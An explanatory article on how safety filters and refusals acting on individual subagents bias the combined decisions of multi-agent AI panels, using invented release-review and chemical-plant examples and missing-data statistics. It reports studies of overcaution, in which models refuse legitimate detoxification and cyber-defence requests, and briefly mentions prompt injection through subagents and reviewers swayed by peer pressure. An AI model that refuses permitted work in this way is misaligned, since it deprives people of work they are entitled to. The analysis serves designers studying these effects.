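# Selection bias from component-level safety filters in multi-agent AI decisions

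## How AI agent panels combine outputs and where safety filters act

Many AI systems put one question to several language-model calls, called *subagents*, and use a rule or model, called the *aggregator*, to combine their outputs into a single decision. Safety mechanisms mostly act before aggregation, on one output at a time. These *component filters* include a model declining to answer and a separate classifier deleting what the model wrote. When a component filter removes outputs based on their content, the combined decision can shift even if every remaining output is sound.

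In a hypothetical example, a software company has five subagents review a new release and score, from 0 to 100, the risk that shipping it would expose customer data. The company holds the release if the average score is 25 or higher. Four reviewers find little and give scores of 10, 15, 15 and 20. The fifth finds an administrator page that works without a password, writes out the exact request an attacker would send to it, and gives a score of 90. The five scores average 30, so the company should hold the release. But a safety classifier misclassifies the request in the fifth review as a hacking attempt and deletes the whole review, including the score. The remaining four scores average 15, so the company ships the release.

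None of the four remaining reviewers did anything wrong; each may have looked at a different part of the code. The *full-panel aggregate*, the result with nothing removed, was 30, while the *surviving outputs* gave 15. When removal depends on content, this gap is *selection bias*. The question for any filtered panel is therefore how its decision differs from the full panel's. Hardly anyone has studied filtering and aggregation together, so much of the answer has to come from related subjects: AI models used as judges, forecasting panels, ranking systems and the statistics of incomplete surveys.

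### Ways of combining outputs

The company used a *mean*, which depends on every output and can shift a lot because of one extreme output. A *median* takes the middle score instead, which in the example is 15 with or without the blocked review. If each reviewer votes ship or hold, a *majority vote* goes from 4–1 to 4–0, and the decision is still to ship. Under both of these rules, the filter leaves the result unchanged only because the lone warning had no effect on it in the first place.

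Scores and votes need answers that fit a scale or a short list of options. For free text, designers often use a model as the aggregator. In standard *best-of-n selection*, one model writes n candidates and a scoring model or judge keeps the best; panels do the same with candidates from different models. The decision then rests on a single output, so a filter either has no effect or replaces the whole answer. If a filter removes the review with the working attack, a judge that would have picked it picks one of the other four, which found little.

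In *synthesis*, another model reads all the candidates and writes a new answer from them. The synthesiser loses the finding itself as well as the number, and it cannot recover the administrator page from four uneventful reviews, however carefully it weighs them. In a *sequential hand-off*, each subagent works on what the previous one produced, so a gap early in the chain changes the input of every later step.

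The choice of aggregator matters a good deal even without a filter. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) compared the combined answers of a mixed team of models with those of a single strong model on 42 tasks. The team's win rate was 0.810 when a judge picked the best candidate, 0.496 with majority vote and 0.179 with synthesis, where 0.5 means no better than the single model. Judge models that had taken no part in the selection confirmed the direction of every result, but found effects 53 to 67% smaller than the original estimates.

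Their model of selection is simple enough to borrow. Let M be the expected quality of a candidate picked at random, O the expected quality of the best candidate, and s the selector's skill, from 0 (no better than a random pick) to 1 (always finds the best). The expected quality of the result is then

Q = s·O + (1 − s)·M

Maryanskyy and colleagues use this to work out what a team gains by adding a member. They do not consider filters, but the same sum run backwards gives what a team loses with a removed output. A skilled selector suffers when the filter takes the best candidate, because O falls. A poor selector suffers less, and if the removed output was below average the result can even improve a little, since M rises. (The straight-line form is a modelling choice, as they say themselves, and quality is in any case a different thing from which way a decision leans.)

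### Where a filter can act

Developers have decent reasons to filter components as well as the final answer. An agent can do harm before it reports anything, by running a command or leaking a file. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) argues that a guard model should judge the whole record of what the agent did, because unsafe behaviour may first appear in planning or in a tool call while the final response looks benign. A subagent may also pick up hostile instructions from a web page and pass them to the aggregator in its output.

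Often, though, the model provider makes this choice instead of the developer. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, built-in protections apply to all prompts and responses of its Gemini models, and nobody can switch them off. Microsoft applies default safety policies to every model in its Azure OpenAI service except the Whisper speech models. Such a filter works on a single call, without access to the other four reviews or the rule that will combine them.

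One filter is part of the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests by writing a *refusal*. Providers deliver these refusals differently. In Structured Outputs, a mode that forces replies into a fixed data format, OpenAI's guide shows the refusal in a separate field because it may not fit the format the developer requested. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists model-written refusals as standard text responses, so a program would have to read the text to detect them. But in a billing guide for its model Fable 5, Anthropic gives these refusals the same "refusal" marker as classifier blocks, so a program has to allow for both the marker and plain text.

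An *input classifier* reads the prompt before the model writes anything. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that fails this check causes the call to fail with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the call returns a response with a block reason and no answer. In a panel, an input block means the subagent's review was never written, so nobody can recover it later. If all five subagents get the same prompt, the classifier will tend to block all of them or none, so it removes reviews selectively only when the subagents receive different material.

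An *output classifier* checks the text a model has generated. Google's configurable filter gives each response a probability score and a severity score for each of four kinds of harm, and blocks at thresholds the developer can set. When it blocks a response, it removes the text, so the program's text variable is `None`, but keeps the finish reason `SAFETY` and the scores. Microsoft's service returns HTTP 200, the code for success, with the finish reason `content_filter` and normally no text. When a program requests several outputs in one call, Microsoft marks the filtered ones individually, so a single successful response can contain a small panel with outputs missing. Microsoft's filter can also fail open, meaning that if it is down or too slow, the output goes through unfiltered with an error note in the results.

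When safety classifiers decline a request to Anthropic's API, the program receives "a normal response, not an error", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response has HTTP status 200, an empty content list, the stop reason `refusal`, and usually a category such as `cyber` or `bio`. The classifiers can also interrupt an answer partway through, in which case developers should discard the partial text. Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger the cyber category, much as in the invented example. Another category covers prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning, for instance in a "reasoning" field beside the answer, and a designer might set up a panel of reviewers this way.

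This kind of refusal is not an error, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. In batch jobs, Anthropic returns a refused request as `succeeded`. A developer can request an automatic retry on another Claude model. The panel then has all its answers, but one comes from a substitute model, whose name appears in the response.

The hardest filter to notice softens text without removing any. OpenAI trains its models to do this. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal is poorly suited to topics like biology and cybersecurity, where a high-level answer may be safe but some cases lead to real harm. They instead train the model on the safety of what it writes. OpenAI says this makes models more conservative about possibly unsafe content even when they comply. A developer can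 get a similar effect by putting a rewriting model between subagent and aggregator. Microsoft's default policies also include "prompt transformation", which acts on the question rather than the answer.

A softened output reaches the program as ordinary text with an ordinary stop reason. If the fifth reviewer had written that access controls "could be tightened" and given 40 instead of 90, the mean would be 20 and the company would ship. A check for missing outputs would find all five present.

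### Four reasons for an empty answer

A panel can lose an output when the model refuses or when a separate classifier or rule issues a *block*. It can also lose one through *abstention*, when the model declines because it is uncertain or lacks information. All other losses are *technical failures*, such as a reply that hits a length limit, a reply the program cannot parse, or an overloaded server.

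Truncated reviews, abstentions, and refusals or blocks mean different things. A truncated review is weak evidence of anything except length, though a reviewer with a lot to report may well write more. An abstention gives some information about the state of the evidence. A refusal or block suggests that the content was close to something dangerous, which is nearly what the company wanted to know from a risk review.

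Research on model internals partly supports distinguishing refusal from abstention. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found a direction in the internal activations of three models that produces abstention, and compared it with a direction that produces safety refusal. When asked the harmless question of who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person when pushed towards abstention, and that it could not provide information on that when pushed equally hard towards refusal. But the two behaviours are linked. When Lim and colleagues pushed the models away from abstention, using a direction derived only from harmless questions, the models answered 72 to 100% of harmful test requests.

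Papers and software use inconsistent terms for this distinction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses "abstention" whether the cause is an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or safety. Anthropic's stop reason `refusal` often marks what is strictly a block by a classifier. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records the same event as `content_filter`. The agent framework Strands Agents has separate names for refusals, content filters, guardrails and truncation.

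The calling program may then discard the labels. A simple program extracts the text from each response and stores an empty value if it finds none. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers always to check the stop reason, but one of its code samples, a function for continuing answers that hit the length limit, would return an empty string after a refusal with no content. It would also return an empty string in another case Anthropic describes, where a reply ends normally after two or three tokens with no content.

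Abstentions can also produce empty outputs by design. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty parameters when the input does not suit the task, because a model that must fill in a format may otherwise make something up. This is sensible for a single call, but in a panel's records it makes an abstention look like a deleted warning. The opposite error also occurs. Anhaia's *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production* describes a handler that logged a polite refusal as a normal answer and sent it to the user. This is only a developer's blog post, but the mistake is easy to make.

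A better-documented case comes from the Brazilian paper *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), which used Claude as a judge to score its Portuguese language model and competing models on a benchmark with six safety items. Claude refused to score two of the six, regardless of what the tested model had answered. The program averaged the other four and reported the result as a safety score, without indicating that a third of the items were missing. The same omission occurred in eight of the project's judging reports.

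This case involved a judge scoring test items rather than a panel making a decision, so it applies only partly to panels. Every model lost the same two items, so the models were still compared on the same set, but the average now covered only the prompts that the judge would grade. Menezes and colleagues identified the affected results by searching their old judging reports for the refusal marker, which was possible only because the files still contained it.

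## How missing outputs bias an average or a vote

The average score of the four items Claude graded equals the average of all six only if the two missing scores would have had the same average. Every panel that drops blocked outputs and averages the rest relies on this condition. Survey statisticians have studied it for half a century, because people who skip a questionnaire often differ from people who answer it. Their purely arithmetic results also hold for a panel of AI subagents, but their findings about how people behave are only a guide.

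In another invented case, a chemical plant asks ten subagents for the probability that a proposed change will cause a serious accident. They answer 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The plant halts a change if the mean estimate is at least 0.10. The mean of all ten is 0.125, so the plant should halt this one. But the three subagents with the highest estimates describe the hazard in detail, and a component filter blocks their reviews as possible instructions for sabotage. The other seven estimates average 0.05, so the plant goes ahead with the change.

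Halting was not necessarily right in this example, since the three worried subagents may all have misread the same drawing. If the true risk is 0.04, the filtered answer of 0.05 is closer to it than the full panel's 0.125, and the filter has improved the decision by luck. Selection bias is the difference between the filtered answer and the full panel's answer, whatever the true risk is. The panel's own error is the difference between its full answer and the true risk, and the two can add up or cancel. They are still worth separating because whoever chose ten reviewers and a mean also chose how much a worried minority should count, and the filter changes that choice without anyone deciding to.

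### Rubin's three cases

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps in a dataset. Textbooks now present Rubin's theory as three cases, which van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale.

If the scale's battery runs out, the lost readings are *missing completely at random*, meaning every reading had the same chance of being lost. The same is true of outputs lost to a filter that holds back one in twenty, chosen at random, for a human audit. Each output then has the same *pass probability*, the chance that it survives the filter. Such a filter can still change a decision. If it removed three of the plant's ten estimates at random, then in 18 of the 120 possible draws the remaining seven would average less than 0.10 and the plant would go ahead. But the average over all 120 draws is exactly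 0.125, the mean of all ten estimates, so over many decisions the errors in the mean cancel.

Now suppose the scale loses more readings on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone has recorded which surface was used. Those readings are *missing at random*, a confusing name for data whose chance of going missing differs between recorded groups but is the same for everyone within a group. In the plant, suppose five subagents read the chemical documentation and average 0.20, while the other five read the electrical documentation and average 0.05. A filter against chemical-weapons information blocks three of the five chemistry reviewers, whatever they concluded. The remaining seven average 0.093 in expectation, and the plant will often go ahead when it should halt. Outputs that are missing at random can therefore bias a plain mean. Because the roles are recorded, the developer can correct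 the bias by averaging each role separately and then averaging the two results, which again gives 0.125 in expectation.

Statisticians call both of these cases *ignorable missingness*. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, worry that practitioners take the term to mean they can forget that anything is missing. It means only that an analyst who uses the recorded facts properly doesn't need to model the filter.

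Reweighting also requires that each group have some chance of surviving, which *Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* (Sundberg, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists as a separate assumption. The Portuguese safety benchmark does not meet this condition. Claude's refusals there depended only on the item, which was recorded, but no score survived for either refused item, and reweighting the other four items' scores cannot produce one.

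A scale that fails more often under heavy objects gives readings that are *missing not at random*, also called *nonignorable missingness*. Whether a value goes missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has used every recorded fact. The plant's actual filter belongs here. Let the three blocked estimates, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, all come from chemistry reviewers. The two surviving chemistry reviewers gave 0.04 and 0.06, which average 0.05, the same as the electrical reviewers. Averaging by role now gives 0.05 and repairs nothing, because the filter chose among the chemistry reviewers by what they had found. (Whether real refusals depend on content in this way is an empirical matter, and the arithmetic below does not settle it.)

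According to Seaman and colleagues, Rubin's paper does not use the term "missing completely at random", which came later. It pairs "missing at random" with a further condition, "observed at random". They also found that later authors disagree on whether "missing at random" describes one particular dataset or the process behind it. They recount an exchange between two statisticians about a dataset with nothing missing. Heitjan called it missing at random, since no gap depended on an unseen value. Diggle disagreed, because a value might have gone missing had it been different. The same disagreement can arise over a panel's estimates. On a day when every estimate is low, the plant's filter blocks nothing and the mean is unbiased, but the filter would still have blocked a high estimate. Heitjan's reading is enough for checking that day's decision, but deciding whether to keep the filter requires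 Diggle's.

More data will not correct the bias that comes from choosing the wrong case. Sundberg and colleagues simulated studies in which some records of who received a treatment were missing, and estimators that relied on the wrong assumption about the missing records stayed biased at any sample size.

### How far an average moves

The size of the shift in a mean follows from a few lines of algebra. Let Y be a subagent's output, and let A be 1 if the output survives and 0 if the filter blocks it. Take all averages over the full panel, with each subagent counted equally, so that P(A = 1) is simply the share of outputs that survive. Multiplying Y by A sets every blocked output to zero and leaves the others alone. The mean of the survivors is therefore

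mean of survivors = mean(Y·A) / P(A = 1)

The covariance of Y and A, which measures whether high outputs tend to go with survival, is by definition

Cov(Y, A) = mean(Y·A) − mean(Y) · P(A = 1)

Solving the second line for mean(Y·A) and putting the result into the first gives

mean of survivors − full mean = Cov(Y, A) / P(A = 1)

In the plant, the seven surviving estimates add up to 0.35, so mean(Y·A) over all ten is 0.035. The covariance is 0.035 − 0.125 × 0.7 = −0.0525. Dividing by 0.7 gives −0.075, which is the fall in the average from 0.125 to 0.05.

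This result follows from arithmetic alone. It requires no assumptions about chance or how the filter works, so it holds even for a single panel on a single day. The sign of the covariance gives the direction of the bias. A filter that tends to remove high scores lowers the mean. If the subagents had scored safety instead of risk, the same filter would have tended to remove low scores and raised the mean, and the plant would still have gone ahead.

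A filter can remove outputs because of their content without biasing the mean. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, mention earnings surveys in which the poorest and the richest are the least likely to answer. Similarly, if a filter blocked alarming and reckless reviews in balancing amounts, the covariance between a review's score and its chance of being blocked could be about zero. The mean would then stay about the same, but the panel would have a narrower range of opinion.

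The same identity also applies in advertising. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a model estimates each advertisement's probability of being relevant, and filters then remove some advertisements before an auction. In the paper's worked example, 1,000 advertisements each have a score of 0.10 and 100 are relevant, so the score matches the true rate. A filter keeps 200 advertisements, of which 40 are relevant. The true rate among those kept is 0.20, so the score of 0.10 is now half the true rate, although the model has not changed. In the live system, the average gap between scores and actual relevance rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, almost entirely because of filtering.

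That is about the closest industrial evidence of a filter making correct scores wrong, but it concerns advertisements, with no refusals and no panel. Somani and colleagues also prove that correct scores stay correct if the filter acts on the score alone, which may be more useful for panels. Scores go wrong when the filter uses other information that bears on the outcome, and a safety classifier that reads a whole review uses other information. Suppose that, among reviews with an estimate of 0.10, the ones that name a concrete failure are both more often right and more often blocked. Then the surviving 0.10s are too high, and an aggregator that learned from complete panels how much weight to give a 0.10 will give these too much. This makes the result more cautious, which is the opposite of the main effect, and nobody seems to have measured it in a panel.

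Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the identity in a form that separates the causes. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. If f is the share of outputs that survive, the standard deviation of A is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this and dividing by f gives

mean of survivors − full mean = ρ · σ · √((1 − f) / f)

Here ρ is the correlation between an output and its survival, and σ is the standard deviation of the outputs in the full panel. For the plant, ρ is about −0.92, σ is about 0.125, and the square root of 0.3/0.7 is about 0.65, so the product is again −0.075.

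The square-root term depends only on how much the filter removes. It is 0.33 when a tenth of the outputs are gone, 1 when half are gone, and 2 when four-fifths are gone. The standard deviation measures how much the subagents disagreed. Had all ten said 0.125, the filter could have removed nine of them harmlessly. (This is slightly awkward for anyone who builds a panel to collect different views, since a panel that succeeds at this has more to lose.)

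In the plant, the correlation of −0.92 is the lowest possible with these ten numbers and three removals, because the filter removed the three highest. But a filter that removes outputs at random will also produce some correlation by chance. Meng shows that the typical size of this chance correlation is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number in the full panel, which is a third for ten subagents. So a correlation of −0.3 in one ten-agent decision is no evidence against the filter, but an average of −0.3 over hundreds of decisions would be.

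No one can calculate ρ from the surviving outputs either because, as Meng points out, everything in the sample has A = 1, so survival doesn't vary and can't be correlated with anything. The surviving outputs are also a poor guide to σ. The seven left in the plant have a standard deviation of 0.024, about a fifth of the full panel's. The developer knows f but has to guess ρ and σ. Chen and colleagues make the general point that many complete datasets are compatible with the same observed data, and nothing in the observed data can tell them apart. If the three blocked estimates had been 0.05 each, the plant would have the same seven numbers on file, and the filter would have done no harm. Without further assumptions, the developer can use the seven numbers only to calculate *worst-case bounds*, the lowest and highest aggregates that any content of the missing outputs could produce.

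Meng's one condition for using the formula is that the recorded values can be trusted, and softened outputs violate it. If no outputs are removed, f is 1 and the formula gives a shift of zero, however far the softening has moved the mean.

### Medians and votes

The median of all ten estimates is 0.055, and the median of the surviving seven is 0.05. As in the software company's panel, the median is stable only because the warning had little effect on it even when included. Since 0.055 is below 0.10, a plant that used the median would have gone ahead even with all ten reviews.

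Some designers want outliers to count for little. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models as legal advisers, takes the median of three AI judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot determine a score. Its developers compared the median with a mean on 168,383 scores and found that, on the two rubrics that need the most professional judgment, switching to the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05. Discounting outliers seems sensible for grading legal memos, but in a hazard review the outlier may come from the only subagent that opened the right file.

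Meng's formula has no version for a median, and Meng calls extending it beyond averages an open problem. A decision with a threshold, however, can be treated as a vote. With an odd number of estimates, halting when the median is at least 0.10 is the same as letting each subagent vote to halt if its own estimate is at least 0.10 and following the majority. With an even number, this equivalence can fail if the middle two estimates straddle the threshold. In the plant, the vote is 4 for halting and 6 against before the filter acts, and 1 for and 6 against afterwards.

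The median resists bias from missing outputs only up to a point, because it can act like a majority vote. If four of nine estimates are 0.05 and five are 0.30, the median is 0.30. If a filter then blocks two of the high estimates, most of the remaining ones are 0.05, and the median drops to 0.05.

Suppose nine subagents vote on the plant's change, and five vote to halt. The filter blocks each halt vote with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and never blocks a vote to proceed, so on average it removes only two of the nine votes. Halting wins only if all five halt votes survive, which has probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If exactly four survive, the vote is tied at 4–4, which has probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 25.9%. Halting loses in the remaining 66.3% of cases. If the plant treats a tie as permission to proceed, it overrides the panel's majority in 92% of cases.

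A vote share is an average of ones and zeros, so the covariance identity covers it too. What a vote adds is the cut-off at one half, and for a large panel the condition for crossing it is simple. Let h be the share of subagents that vote to halt. Let a halt vote have pass probability p_H and a proceed vote pass probability p_P. The surviving halt votes are then close to h·p_H as a share of the full panel, and the surviving proceed votes are close to (1 − h)·p_P. A majority for halting, with h above one half, turns into a majority for proceeding when h·p_H is smaller than (1 − h)·p_P, which rearranges to

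h / (1 − h) < p_P / p_H

If halt votes pass the filter with probability 0.6 and other votes with probability 1, the right-hand side is 1.67, and the filter reverses any halt majority between 50% and 62.5%. Five of the nine subagents voted to halt, a 55.6% majority that falls within this range. A filter that blocks one halt vote in ten reverses majorities only up to 52.6%, while one that blocks half of them reverses majorities up to two-thirds.

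Only the ratio of the pass probabilities matters in this condition. A filter that blocks half of the proceed votes and 70% of the halt votes has a ratio of 1.67, so it has the same effect on the outcome as one that blocks no proceed votes and 40% of the halt votes. A filter that blocks 90% of all votes regardless of content does not reverse any large vote. A developer therefore can't tell from the overall block rate on a dashboard whether filtering could reverse the vote.

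Lowering the share of votes needed to halt changes when the filter can prevent a halt, but doesn't solve the problem. If the plant halts whenever more than a third of the surviving votes favour halting, the same filter (passing 60% of halt votes and every proceed vote) prevents a halt when the original halt share is between 33.3% and 45.5%. The nine-agent panel would usually be safe under that rule, but a panel with four halt votes out of ten would be at risk.

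### What more subagents do

A developer who sees a panel make mistakes may add members. The usual argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) states that if each juror is right with the same probability above one half, and the jurors vote independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. With the filter in place, adding members instead makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The table keeps the 5:4 split in favour of halting and the 40% chance of losing each halt vote, and changes only the size of the panel.

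| Subagents | Votes to halt / proceed | Halt wins | Tie | Halt loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 / 4 | 7.8% | 25.9% | 66.3% |
| 27 | 15 / 12 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 90.9% |
| 45 | 25 / 20 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 97.1% |
| 90 | 50 / 40 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

In the small panel, the full majority sometimes survives because the filter happens to miss most of the halt votes. This is less likely in a larger panel, where the surviving vote settles at three to halt for every four to proceed and the full panel's majority almost never wins. Enlarging the panel makes a halt majority more likely to win if its share of the full vote is above 62.5%, and less likely if its share is below that. With six halt votes out of nine, halting wins only 54% of the time, but with sixty out of ninety it wins more than nine times in ten.

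A majority vote magnified a shared shift in this way in experiments with AI reviewers, though the shift had another cause. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six reviewers judged items from six safety datasets after reading a message, supposedly from a peer, that gave the wrong label. Compared with a silent peer, the message raised the reviewers' average false-alarm rate from 56.5% to 87.5% and the majority vote's rate from 43% to 100%. The plant's filter shifts votes in the opposite direction, toward too little alarm, but in both cases the shift happens before the votes are counted.

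The bias in an average stays the same size as the panel grows, but the random error around the average shrinks, so the bias grows relative to the uncertainty that anyone would report. Meng's formula for the bias does not include panel size, so with the same ρ, σ and f, the plant's mean is 0.075 too low with ten subagents or with a thousand. Meng shows that the error divided by the standard error under random removal is ρ·√(N − 1), which is −2.8 for the ten subagents and −29 for a thousand with estimates in the same proportions. He sums this up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" and calls it the Big Data Paradox.

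Meng's main case is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, people who intended to vote for Donald Trump were very slightly less likely to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005. Meng calculates that this would make reports from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, about as accurate as a proper random sample of 400.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) traces the errors of very large COVID-19 vaccination surveys to the same mechanism. One of these surveys, run through Facebook, estimated uptake at 70% in May 2021, when the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India with government records. The larger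 survey, with a typical sample of 25,000, was off by 37% on average, compared with 14% for the smaller one, which had a typical sample of 2,700.

A correlation of −0.005 ruins a poll because the population runs to hundreds of millions, but in the plant's panel of ten it would move the mean by only 0.0004, which nobody would notice. A small panel is at risk from large correlations, such as the one created by a filter that removes the three most worried of ten reviews. Tiny correlations matter for systems that pool many thousands of model calls, and then only if the correlation stays the same as the number of calls grows. It probably would if every call went through the same filter with the same kind of prompt.

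### When the filter blocks subagents together

The nine-agent calculation treated the filter's decision on each vote as independent, which will be wrong for many panels. Developers often build a panel by calling one model several times, so the subagents that vote to halt may describe the same hazard in nearly the same words. If one of these outputs triggers the filter, the others probably will too.

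In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's wording varies). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests were refused on some tries and answered fully or partly on others. The rest got the same treatment all 20 times. This is some evidence that repeated calls to one model with the same request will usually all be refused or all be answered.

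Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate this for panels. First, most of the requests were blatant, and a model is likely to treat a blatant request the same way each time. Decisions were much less stable where the boundary was unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89% of the copyright requests, compared with 22% of the hacking requests. A hazard review written for the plant's own engineers is closer to the unclear cases. Second, Larsen measured models refusing a request, whereas an output classifier assesses a finished review, and reviews of the same hazard differ somewhat from one another.

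In the extreme case, the filter blocks all five halt votes together with probability 0.4 and otherwise blocks none. Halting then wins 5–4 in 60% of cases and loses 0–4 in the other 40%. This is an improvement for this panel, since halting won only 7.8% of the time when the filter blocked votes separately. The plant's mean also does better when blocks occur together. It falls below 0.10 in about half of all cases if the filter blocks each of the three highest estimates separately with probability 0.4, but in 40% if it blocks all three together with the same probability.

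The trouble is that the 40% no longer depends on the size of the panel or on the size of the majority. Ninety subagents lose the halt decision as often as nine do. A halt majority of 80%, which a large panel with separate blocks would almost always preserve, also loses in 40% of cases. Dietrich and List prove a close counterpart for human juries. When all jurors see the same body of evidence, adding jurors brings the chance of a correct verdict only up to the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Extra jurors average out one another's misreadings, but they cannot average out a hair that the wind blew onto the crime scene. A block that hits all halt votes at once plays the same part in a panel, and the ceiling here is 60%. (The theorem is about evidence shared by all jurors and has no filter in it, so the match is in the structure of the argument.)

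Most real panels will fall somewhere between separate and joint blocking. Let φ be the correlation between the survival of one halt vote and another. With m halt votes, each with a pass probability of 0.6, the surviving share has an average of 0.6 and a variance of

0.24 · (1 + (m − 1)·φ) / m

If φ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as m grows, which is why the large panels in the table were so predictable. If φ is above zero, the variance never falls below 0.24·φ, so the outcome stays partly random at any panel size.

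Nobody appears to have measured φ for safety blocks in a panel. The nearest figure is the correlation between judges' errors in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. He converts this into a number of effectively independent votes using a survey sampling formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ), where k is the number of judges. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority was right 72% of the time on the main dataset, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

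If blocks were correlated as strongly as these errors, the surviving share of halt votes would keep a standard deviation of about 0.31 however many subagents the plant added. With the votes split 5 to 4 for halting, halt wins only if more than 80% of its votes survive, so even a very large panel would still sometimes decide to halt. But correlated blocking would also overturn many larger halt majorities that would survive if each vote were blocked independently.

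Using models from different companies should weaken the link, since each company has its own refusal training and classifiers, but Kohli's judges came from seven model families and still made many of the same mistakes. Different filters also add another bias. If one company's filter is stricter than the others', that company's model will be under-represented among the remaining outputs, whatever it tends to conclude. The developer can at least correct for this bias, because they can tell which model the program called.

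The difference between separate and joint blocking is greatest when the subagents agree. If all nine vote to halt and the filter blocks each vote separately with probability 0.4, the aggregator receives no votes about once in 3,800 decisions. If the filter blocks the votes together with the same probability, this happens in two out of five decisions.

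## Whether safety refusals depend on the content they remove

The chemical plant's estimate fell because its filter blocked the three most worried reviewers. Real filters may not behave like this. Most research on refusals is about which requests a model declines. This is of limited use to a panel's designer because the subagents in a panel often all receive the same request.

Refusal is *input-dependent* if its probability changes with the prompt. It is *output-dependent* if, among subagents with the same prompt, its probability changes with what each would have answered. The covariance that sets the bias of a mean splits into these two parts. With Y and A as before and X for the prompt, over any collection of outputs,

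Cov(Y, A) = mean of Cov(Y, A | X) + Cov(mean(Y | X), P(A = 1 | X))

The term containing Cov(Y, A | X) compares answers to the same prompt, so only refusals that depend on the output contribute to it. The last term compares different prompts, so it is zero within a panel whose members share a prompt, however often the model refuses.

Suppose the plant asks one panel of ten subagents about a chlorine tank and another panel of ten about new lighting. The chlorine estimates average 0.20 and the lighting estimates 0.02. The model refuses three of the chlorine calls, regardless of what those subagents would have concluded, and none of the lighting calls. Each panel's mean is still right on average. But if the plant pools the remaining estimates to report its average risk for the year, it gets about 0.094 instead of 0.11, because all the missing estimates were about the more dangerous topic.

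### Which requests models refuse

There is plenty of evidence that refusals depend on the input, some of it from hate-speech detoxification, in which a model rewrites an abusive post in neutral language while keeping its meaning. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models about 47,000 abusive English posts from three datasets. Because the request is legitimate, they counted every refusal as a false refusal, along with rewrites that came with moral advice. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and dataset.

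Models mostly refused the posts that a separate classifier scored as more toxic, except for Mistral on two of the datasets and Gemma 2 9B on one. Swearing mattered less than toxicity or the post's target, and in one dataset only about a fifth of the refused posts contained any. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among refusals as in the data overall. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex.

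Refusals also depended on the language of the post. When Im and colleagues translated English posts into Chinese, had the model detoxify them in Chinese, and translated the results back into English, the refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%.

Posts about religion may differ from other posts in more than their target, so these ratios do not isolate the effect of naming a group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, isolated that effect by varying only the group named. They inserted each of 41 groups into 800 templates asking for harmful text about a group, then sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. A model should refuse all of these prompts, so any difference in refusal rates between groups is a flaw in the safeguard.

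Among religions, all three models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Two models also refused more often for transgender men and women than for men and women in general. The third, GPT-4o, showed no significant difference by gender, the only case where a model showed none for an attribute. Since only the name of the group changed, these results are the clearest evidence that refusal depends on the input.

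Computer security is closer to the software company's panel. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for legitimate defence, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024, so current models may refuse at different rates.

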